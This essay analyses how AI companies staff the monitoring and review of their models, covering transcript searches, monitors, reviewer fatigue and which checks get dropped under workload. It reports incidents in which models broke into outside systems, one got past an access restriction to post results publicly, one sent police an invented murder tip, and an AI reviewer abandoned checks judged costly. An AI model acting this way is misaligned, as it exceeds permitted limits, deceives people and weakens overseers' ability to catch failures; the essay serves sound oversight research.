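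Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did during a task. It wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. The agent missed some, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff discovered the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

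Nobody had noticed that incident for about seven months. Preparing for an outside review exposed a gap in the company's own search, though a short-handed team might see such reviews as a distraction because they take up staff time.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

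People could not have done this by reading. The table assumes five minutes per transcript and a reviewer who works 208 eight-hour shifts a year, the figure the FAA uses for a controller:

| What people would read | Transcripts | Hours | Reviewers needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the search | 481 million | 40 million | About 24,000 |
| Everything the first scan flagged | 9.2 million | 767,000 | About 460 |
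| One in 1,000 of those flagged | 9,200 | 767 | About half of one |

Five minutes is an invented figure, and probably too short for reviewing a transcript of an agent that worked for hours. Even so, the number of people an oversight team needs depends far more on how much of the review it automates than on how many transcripts it has. If the review is automated, people can spend their time checking whether it works.

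Finding all four known incidents was a useful but limited check of this kind. A scan that misses a quarter of such incidents would still catch all four about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The check was also limited because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

Reviewing a random sample of cases that no alarm has flagged can reveal problems that nobody has thought to look for. Reading 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag would take 250 hours at five minutes each. If reviewers found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts has a problem, but up to 472,000 could still have one. Sampling is good at revealing common failures that the alarms miss, but it will almost never find a single break-in among millions of ordinary records.

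OpenAI evaluates its monitors in several ways, including audits of current internal traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Tests on recorded incidents can only show whether a monitor catches problems that someone has already found. Audits can also find new problems that the monitor missed, if they include traffic that raised no alarm.

### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to assess new models, compared with months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

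Both accounts could be right. Automation can finish the same tasks in less time, but it doesn't give people more time to notice something they hadn't thought to test.

OpenAI later reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model designed to work on its own for long periods had behaved in ways its pre-release tests had not captured. This happened during limited internal use. In one case, the model was told to post results only on Slack, the workplace chat service, but it got past a restriction on outside access and also posted them on a public website.

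The company paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking each action separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Making the user the first human reviewer saves specialists' time, but the check may be more lenient because the user wants the task finished.

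OpenAI's existing tests could miss the failures because they were built for models that work for shorter periods, so spending longer on the same tests might not have helped. OpenAI does not blame the failures on hurried testing, but long tasks do set a minimum on testing time. If a task takes a model a week, testers have to wait a week for the result, and extra staff can't shorten the wait.

It is harder to establish how much time OpenAI's testers get now, and even who they are is disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if the report is right, testing capacity may not have fallen, because the same people may be doing the same work in other teams.

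OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to an article quoted on the blog thezvi. OpenAI had recently paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was still holding back a larger training run. Like the FAA's limits on flights, a pause reduces incoming work when the people responsible for safety aren't ready for it.

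### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. In an automated test, the model had to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which contained a police form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

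Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police learned about it when Anthropic notified them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). By then 81 days had passed. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

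Anthropic disclosed the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. It said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

Staffing is not known to have contributed to the delay. Fortune mentions no shortage, and there are other plausible explanations. The instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, so a monitor that looked for broken rules might not have flagged the submission. The spam filter also kept the tip from the people most likely to complain about it. The search of 481 million transcripts, which Anthropic reported four weeks before it told the police, was designed to find models breaking into outside systems, so it would not necessarily have flagged a made-up tip.

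Anthropic also seems to have seen detection as the problem. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". More reviewers would have helped only if the monitoring had flagged the case for review.

A staff shortage could still have contributed to the delay, for instance if an alert sat unread or nobody had time to search older transcripts. To find out, an investigator would need to know whether and when the monitoring first flagged the tip, when a person first read the transcript, and when someone contacted the police. The same dates for a few hundred ordinary alerts would show whether the delay was unusual.

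### What could widen the gap

Model progress can add to the workload even if the number of models stays the same. OpenAI expects agents to work for hours, days or weeks, and a reviewer may have to follow a whole session to see where a series of individually acceptable steps is leading. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. In *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) discuss this concern about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

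Better tools can offset some of the effects of understaffing. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards for long-running models deliberately cautious. It has since tuned them to interrupt people less often, and says this did not weaken them. If nine alerts in ten are false and tuning removes half of the false ones, reviewers have 45% fewer alerts to read. But tuning could also remove some of the real alerts.

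#### Departures

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at leading AI companies resigned within about a week of each other in February. In July, OpenAI announced that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*.

More resignations followed in the autumn. On September 9, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026).

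If many oversight staff took Bengio's advice, the teams they left would have less capacity at first, since replacements need time to learn a company's models and tools. But it isn't known how many have, and a list of well-publicised resignations is a poor measure of staffing because it leaves out new hires and people who left quietly. Some of those who resigned may not have worked in oversight, and some moved to similar employers. Chang notes that several former OpenAI staff had already gone to Anthropic, so the industry did not lose them.

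#### Government budgets

CAISI, a public testing body, is part of a US government agency funded by Congress, so a shutdown or budget cut could reduce its testing just as companies release more models. Air traffic controllers had to keep working during the 2025 shutdown. CAISI's testers might have to stay at home unless the agency classed their work as essential, and companies might not delay their releases.

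#### Outside auditors

New demands for oversight can also stretch the people who do it. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and in December they agreed on dates. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

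Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that none of these commitments sets a minimum team size or a date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline with a team of two and an auditor who had not yet started.

In the short run, the accord may increase workload more than capacity. Auditors need documents, transcripts and explanations, mostly from staff who already do the monitoring. Six companies hiring at the same time may also compete for the same specialists, and an auditor who recruits from a company's safety team strengthens external oversight but weakens the company's own. Over a longer period, the effect could reverse if auditors find that a team is too small and the board expands it.

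### Is there a staffing standard?

No published standard appears to specify how many people an AI oversight function needs. Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to provide appropriate human, financial and computing resources for managing the most serious risks, but they decide the numbers themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body could in principle set staffing levels.

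Without a staffing standard, nobody can say that an oversight team is 20% understaffed, as people can about a control tower. A team could fill every budgeted post and still be badly overstretched, much as a US Navy ship could look nearly fully crewed when measured against its funded positions.

A company could calculate a staffing standard for work that arrives as alerts much as the FAA does. Suppose its monitors send people 200 alerts on a busy day, and each takes half an hour to review properly, for a total of 100 hours. If reviewers can spend five hours of each shift on alerts, the company needs 20 of them on duty. Multiplying by 1.82, the FAA's earlier allowance for days off, leave and training, gives a staff of 37. If alerts rose by half, the company would need a staff of 55.

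Investigations are harder to plan for because they are irregular and vary in size. A company could keep a few investigators in reserve, as a fire service does, or move reviewers from alerts to the investigation whenever a serious incident occurs. The second option is cheaper, but it leaves the fewest people watching for new incidents just after one has happened.

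## Which AI oversight checks would be dropped first

AI oversight staff who run short of time would probably first drop the checks nobody is waiting for, such as reading random samples of transcripts, following up closed incidents and re-testing models after updates. No company has published a record of what its oversight staff stopped doing in that situation, so this prediction is inferred from the behavior of nurses, controllers, examiners and judges, and it could be wrong.

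### Scoring the tasks

In other fields, tasks seemed more likely to get done during a staff shortage if they had a deadline, if an alarm or a waiting colleague prompted them, if skipping them left a gap in the records, or if failure showed quickly. Tasks whose benefits came later were less likely to get done. In the table, an oversight task gets one point for each protective feature, or half a point if the feature applies only partly. The scores are judgements about how oversight teams probably work, and nobody has measured them.

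| Task | Deadline | Prompt | Gap in records | Failure shows soon | Benefit comes soon | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upkeep of tests and procedures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow-up of closed incidents | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Re-testing after updates | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Second reviewers | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| Depth of review per alert | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1½ |
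| Low-severity alerts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 2½ |
| High-severity alerts | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4½ |
| Release tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 4½ |

By definition, no event triggers random sampling. If nobody reads this week's sample, no queue grows and no one complains. Most samples also turn up nothing, so even a diligent reader has little to report. Following up a closed incident means checking that the fix worked, weeks after the incident was marked closed. After a small update, the model's earlier test results are still on file and can be mistaken for current ones.

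Weighting the five features equally is arbitrary, but other weights would change only the middle of the table. Sampling and upkeep score zero on every feature, so no weighting could rank them above the other tasks. Release tests and high-severity alerts match or beat every other task on each feature, so no weighting could rank another task above them. Re-testing could move above second reviewers or low-severity alerts if visible failure counted for more than the other features.

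Depth of review is the hardest to place in the order of cuts. Hollnagel thought overloaded people begin by looking at everything more superficially, and promoted patent examiners seemed to search less while still deciding every case. Reviewers might therefore spend a few minutes less on each alert before they cut anything else. But a reviewer has to open an alert and write something before closing it, so depth can't fall to zero the way sampling can.

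Developers would keep release tests because a launch depends on them, but the launch date limits how long the tests can take. For example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave its testers days instead of months.

### A team with 400 hours a week

Suppose an oversight team has 400 working hours a week, divided as in the first column below. The team then loses 30% of its hours, leaving 280, while the work created by alerts grows by 20%, from 140 hours to 168. Release tests and alerts together now need 288 hours, eight more than the team has.

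| Task | Normal week | After the cut | With sampling protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release tests | 120 | 117 | 82 |
| Alerts | 140 | 163 | 168 |
| Random sampling | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Follow-up | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Upkeep of tests and procedures | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 280 | 280 |

If the prediction is right, sampling, follow-up and upkeep all stop. The team can make up the missing eight hours by skipping some second readings or working about 3% faster. Its weekly report still shows almost every release test finished and almost every alert closed. The team does 65% of the work it should be doing, which now totals 428 hours, but the report doesn't show this because nobody set targets for work other than release tests and alerts.

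Even the number of errors caught can look good while reviewers miss many others. In the notation of *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, $V$ outputs need review, a share $p$ of them contain errors, and reviewers detect a share $d$ of those. The organisation then sees $Vpd$ errors and misses $Vp(1-d)$.

At half an hour per alert, the invented team goes from reviewing 280 alerts a week to 336. Suppose one in ten is a real problem, and reviewers catch 80% of these in a normal week but 70% when they are rushed and have fewer second readers. The number of problems caught would rise from about 22 a week to about 24, which would look like a small improvement to a manager who counts only those, but the number missed would rise from about six to about ten.

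### Protecting part of the sampling

Now suppose managers reserve 30 hours a week for sampling and refuse to shorten the release tests. Alerts take 168 of the remaining 250 hours, leaving 82 for tests that need 120. The team can test roughly two releases in the time it used to test three, so the others are delayed, as flights are when the FAA is short of controllers.

The shortage now delays releases, which gives the people waiting for them a reason to ask for more staff. Follow-up and upkeep still get no staff time. Even if the company stopped releasing models, the other four tasks would need 308 hours, so delaying releases alone can't make up for the lost staff.

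In thirty hours, the team could read 360 unflagged transcripts at five minutes each. Even if all of them were clean, up to about one in 120 of the rest could have a problem. The team might learn more at first by re-reading alerts that colleagues had closed as harmless. If about 310 of these alerts a week include ten real problems, re-reading 60 of them each week would find about two, enough to show within a few weeks that the completion figures are misleading.

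### How people review AI output under load

Some recent evidence comes from people reviewing AI output. A coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs, can ask its user for permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers handled such requests. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. The testers stopped it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%.

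Reviewers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Most of the failure was there from the start, as it was with hand washing, so more staff and shorter sessions would have solved only a small part of the problem.

The testers were not safety specialists and were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automated reviewer to replace these requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how late in a session the dangerous command appeared.

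In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the tool's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A plan asks for one decision about a whole task, while permission requests can number in the hundreds. People may check more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make, though some probably rejected plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger.

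Users also remove the check themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents handling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request left out what the command would do. The reports can't show how often automatic approval causes damage, because people write them only after something has gone wrong. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

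The evidence from code review is more mixed. Programmers propose changes to shared code through pull requests, which colleagues can examine before accepting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Humans alone reviewed only 10% of those with a recorded review.

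The apparent collapse of human checking disappears in projects that received both AI-written and human-written pull requests. In those projects, 71% of AI-written requests had a review, against 65% of human-written ones. The counts from Duma and colleagues imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written requests and 31% of the human-written ones. However, about a quarter of people's comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, compared with less than 2% on human-written code.

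Another result suggests that people scrutinize AI-generated code more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code was worse. None of these studies measured how busy the reviewers were.

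Programmers believe that review load affects how well they review code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses their articles and posts to develop a theory that a heavier load makes reviews shallower and reviewers less motivated. According to the theory, reviewers also learn less from shallow reviews, which makes their later reviews worse. The paper presents the theory as a proposal for others to test, and notes that studies of largely the same data have reached opposite conclusions about how reviewers treat AI-written code.

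Doctors vary widely in how much they check AI-written notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write up consultations, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes. While 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The survey doesn't show whether those who corrected few notes had better software or less time to check.

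### What automated reviewers change

An AI company can nearly avoid the fatigue that affects hospital nurses by using an automated reviewer. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only six that it allowed.

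Automation can also leave people with few alerts to review. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor examined tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions, many of them deliberate tests, produced a moderate alert that needed human review, and none produced an alert at the highest level. At half an hour each, reviewing 1,000 alerts over five months would take about 23 hours a week. A small team could do that and still have time for sampling, so the shortage of reviewer time in the 400-hour example might never occur.

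This is probably the best argument against the predicted order, but the number of alerts also depends on the monitor's sensitivity, so a low count could mean that there were few problems or that the monitor missed many. To find out which, someone has to check unflagged sessions, and that is the task predicted to be dropped first.

AI can also do part of that job. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to examine conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's published rules for its models. The judges found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed. But because the search starts from unhappy users rather than a random sample, it will tend to miss failures that upset nobody.

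Automated reviewers can skip checks without being tired. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model reviewed financial drafts written by another. The reviewer's instructions included the costs involved, and it could look up the original figures. In almost every review it looked up either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the point where checking stopped being worth the cost. The experiment covered one model on one task, but it suggests that an automated reviewer could abandon a check entirely if its operator made checking look too expensive.

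AI reviewers can also give poor feedback. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Ferdous, 2026) compared 3,109 pull requests, each reviewed either only by people or only by AI agents. The agents often gave feedback of little use, and programmers abandoned more of the pull requests that only agents had reviewed. Projects may have left their less promising pull requests to the agents, which would explain some of the difference.

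#### The cases left for people

People still have to judge the hard cases. When the automated reviewer in Anthropic's tool blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user, who then has to decide in the very sessions where something may be wrong.

Someone who checks an AI's verdict may also just adopt it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not vary workload. But if experience gives some protection, an oversight team that loses its senior people becomes more likely to accept the AI's errors, as well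 as having fewer hours for checking.

#### When automation shortens the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, worked out mathematically when AI assistance relieves an overloaded team. In their model, an AI drafts the work, a person reviews the draft, and some of the errors that escape come back later as extra work. Assistance reduces the total workload only if

$$r + p\mu < \tau$$

Here $r$ is the time spent reviewing a draft, $p$ the chance that an error escapes and returns, $\mu$ the time needed to repair it, and $\tau$ the time the task takes without AI.

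Suppose the team from the 400-hour example wants to keep 20 hours a week for sampling and still finish its release tests. It has 140 hours for 336 alerts, or 25 minutes each instead of 30. Suppose also that an AI-drafted assessment takes 10 minutes to review, that errors escape review 15% of the time, and that each escaped error takes 90 minutes to repair. Each alert assessed with AI would then take an average of 10 + 13.5 = 23.5 minutes, so the team would have to use AI drafts for more than 77% of its alerts. If errors escaped more than 22% of the time, using AI would add to the workload.

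Hurrying can also increase the average time. If reviewers spent five minutes instead of ten and the share of escaped errors rose to 25%, the average would rise to 27.5 minutes.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that, given the costs in their model, reviewers with a long queue should rationally check only the riskier drafts and spend less time even on those. This supports the prediction that reviewers will check less thoroughly and neglect low-severity alerts, although the result comes from a model and not from observing real reviewers. The temptation could be stronger in oversight, because an error in a customer's order returns as a complaint, while an unsafe session that a reviewer closes as harmless may never come back. Careless reviewing can therefore shorten the queue permanently.

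### Would a company wait?

An AI company can also hold back a model, as OpenAI did when it paused access to its long-running model for more testing. An employee quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* was encouraged that the company had done this even though it set back its own research somewhat. Thezvi replies that it is bad news when such a step counts as good news. OpenAI can also add capacity without hiring. According to thezvi, its chief executive said it had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

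Competition discourages delaying a release to complete checks. In the 400-hour example, protecting half of the sampling delays about one release in three. Customers notice a delay at once, and a rival may release first, whereas skipping the sample has no consequences that week. Factory supervisors who postponed maintenance faced much the same choice.

A company could change which checks are dropped first by making something it wants depend on the neglected ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a major training run. Its guidelines also cover investigations of misalignment incidents. If training couldn't continue until someone had documented the follow-up of earlier incidents, follow-up would gain a deadline, a prompt and a complete record,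 raising its score in the table from ½ to 3. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and staff can fill in a required record without doing the check, as happened at the Manhattan jail.

Another advantage of oversight over nursing is that a missed transcript review, unlike a missed blood pressure reading, can be done later. Anthropic's staff found the fourth break-in in August by reading transcripts from January. A team can therefore make up for missed sampling after a surge if the company keeps the transcripts, though a late discovery can't undo what the model did.

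### What would prove the order wrong

The best test would be a log of hours per task from a team that had lost staff, or whose alerts had grown faster than its hiring. Several results would count against the prediction:

- Sampling and follow-up lose no larger a share of their hours than alerts do. This would contradict the central claim.
- Releases slip while sampling continues. Companies would then be using delay as their first response.
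- Time per alert falls sharply before sampling does, which would favour Hollnagel's order.
- Low-severity alerts pile up while second reviewers carry on as before.
- Reviewers catch planted test cases as often in busy weeks as in quiet ones. A shortage would then not be making their reviews any less careful.

The order could also be correct for reasons other than the features in the table. Those features would not explain much if a company gave sampling a weekly deadline and published the number of transcripts read, but staff still dropped it just as quickly.

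These tests need records that don't depend on the reviewers' own accounts, such as system logs of what a reviewer opened and for how long. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance rates change as people tire, and auditing decisions afterwards. The outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could ask for both.

A year without a serious incident would be weak evidence against the predicted order in which checks are dropped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that human oversight can be overwhelmed long before any particular failure gets through. A team that has stopped sampling is also less likely to find the failures that do get through.
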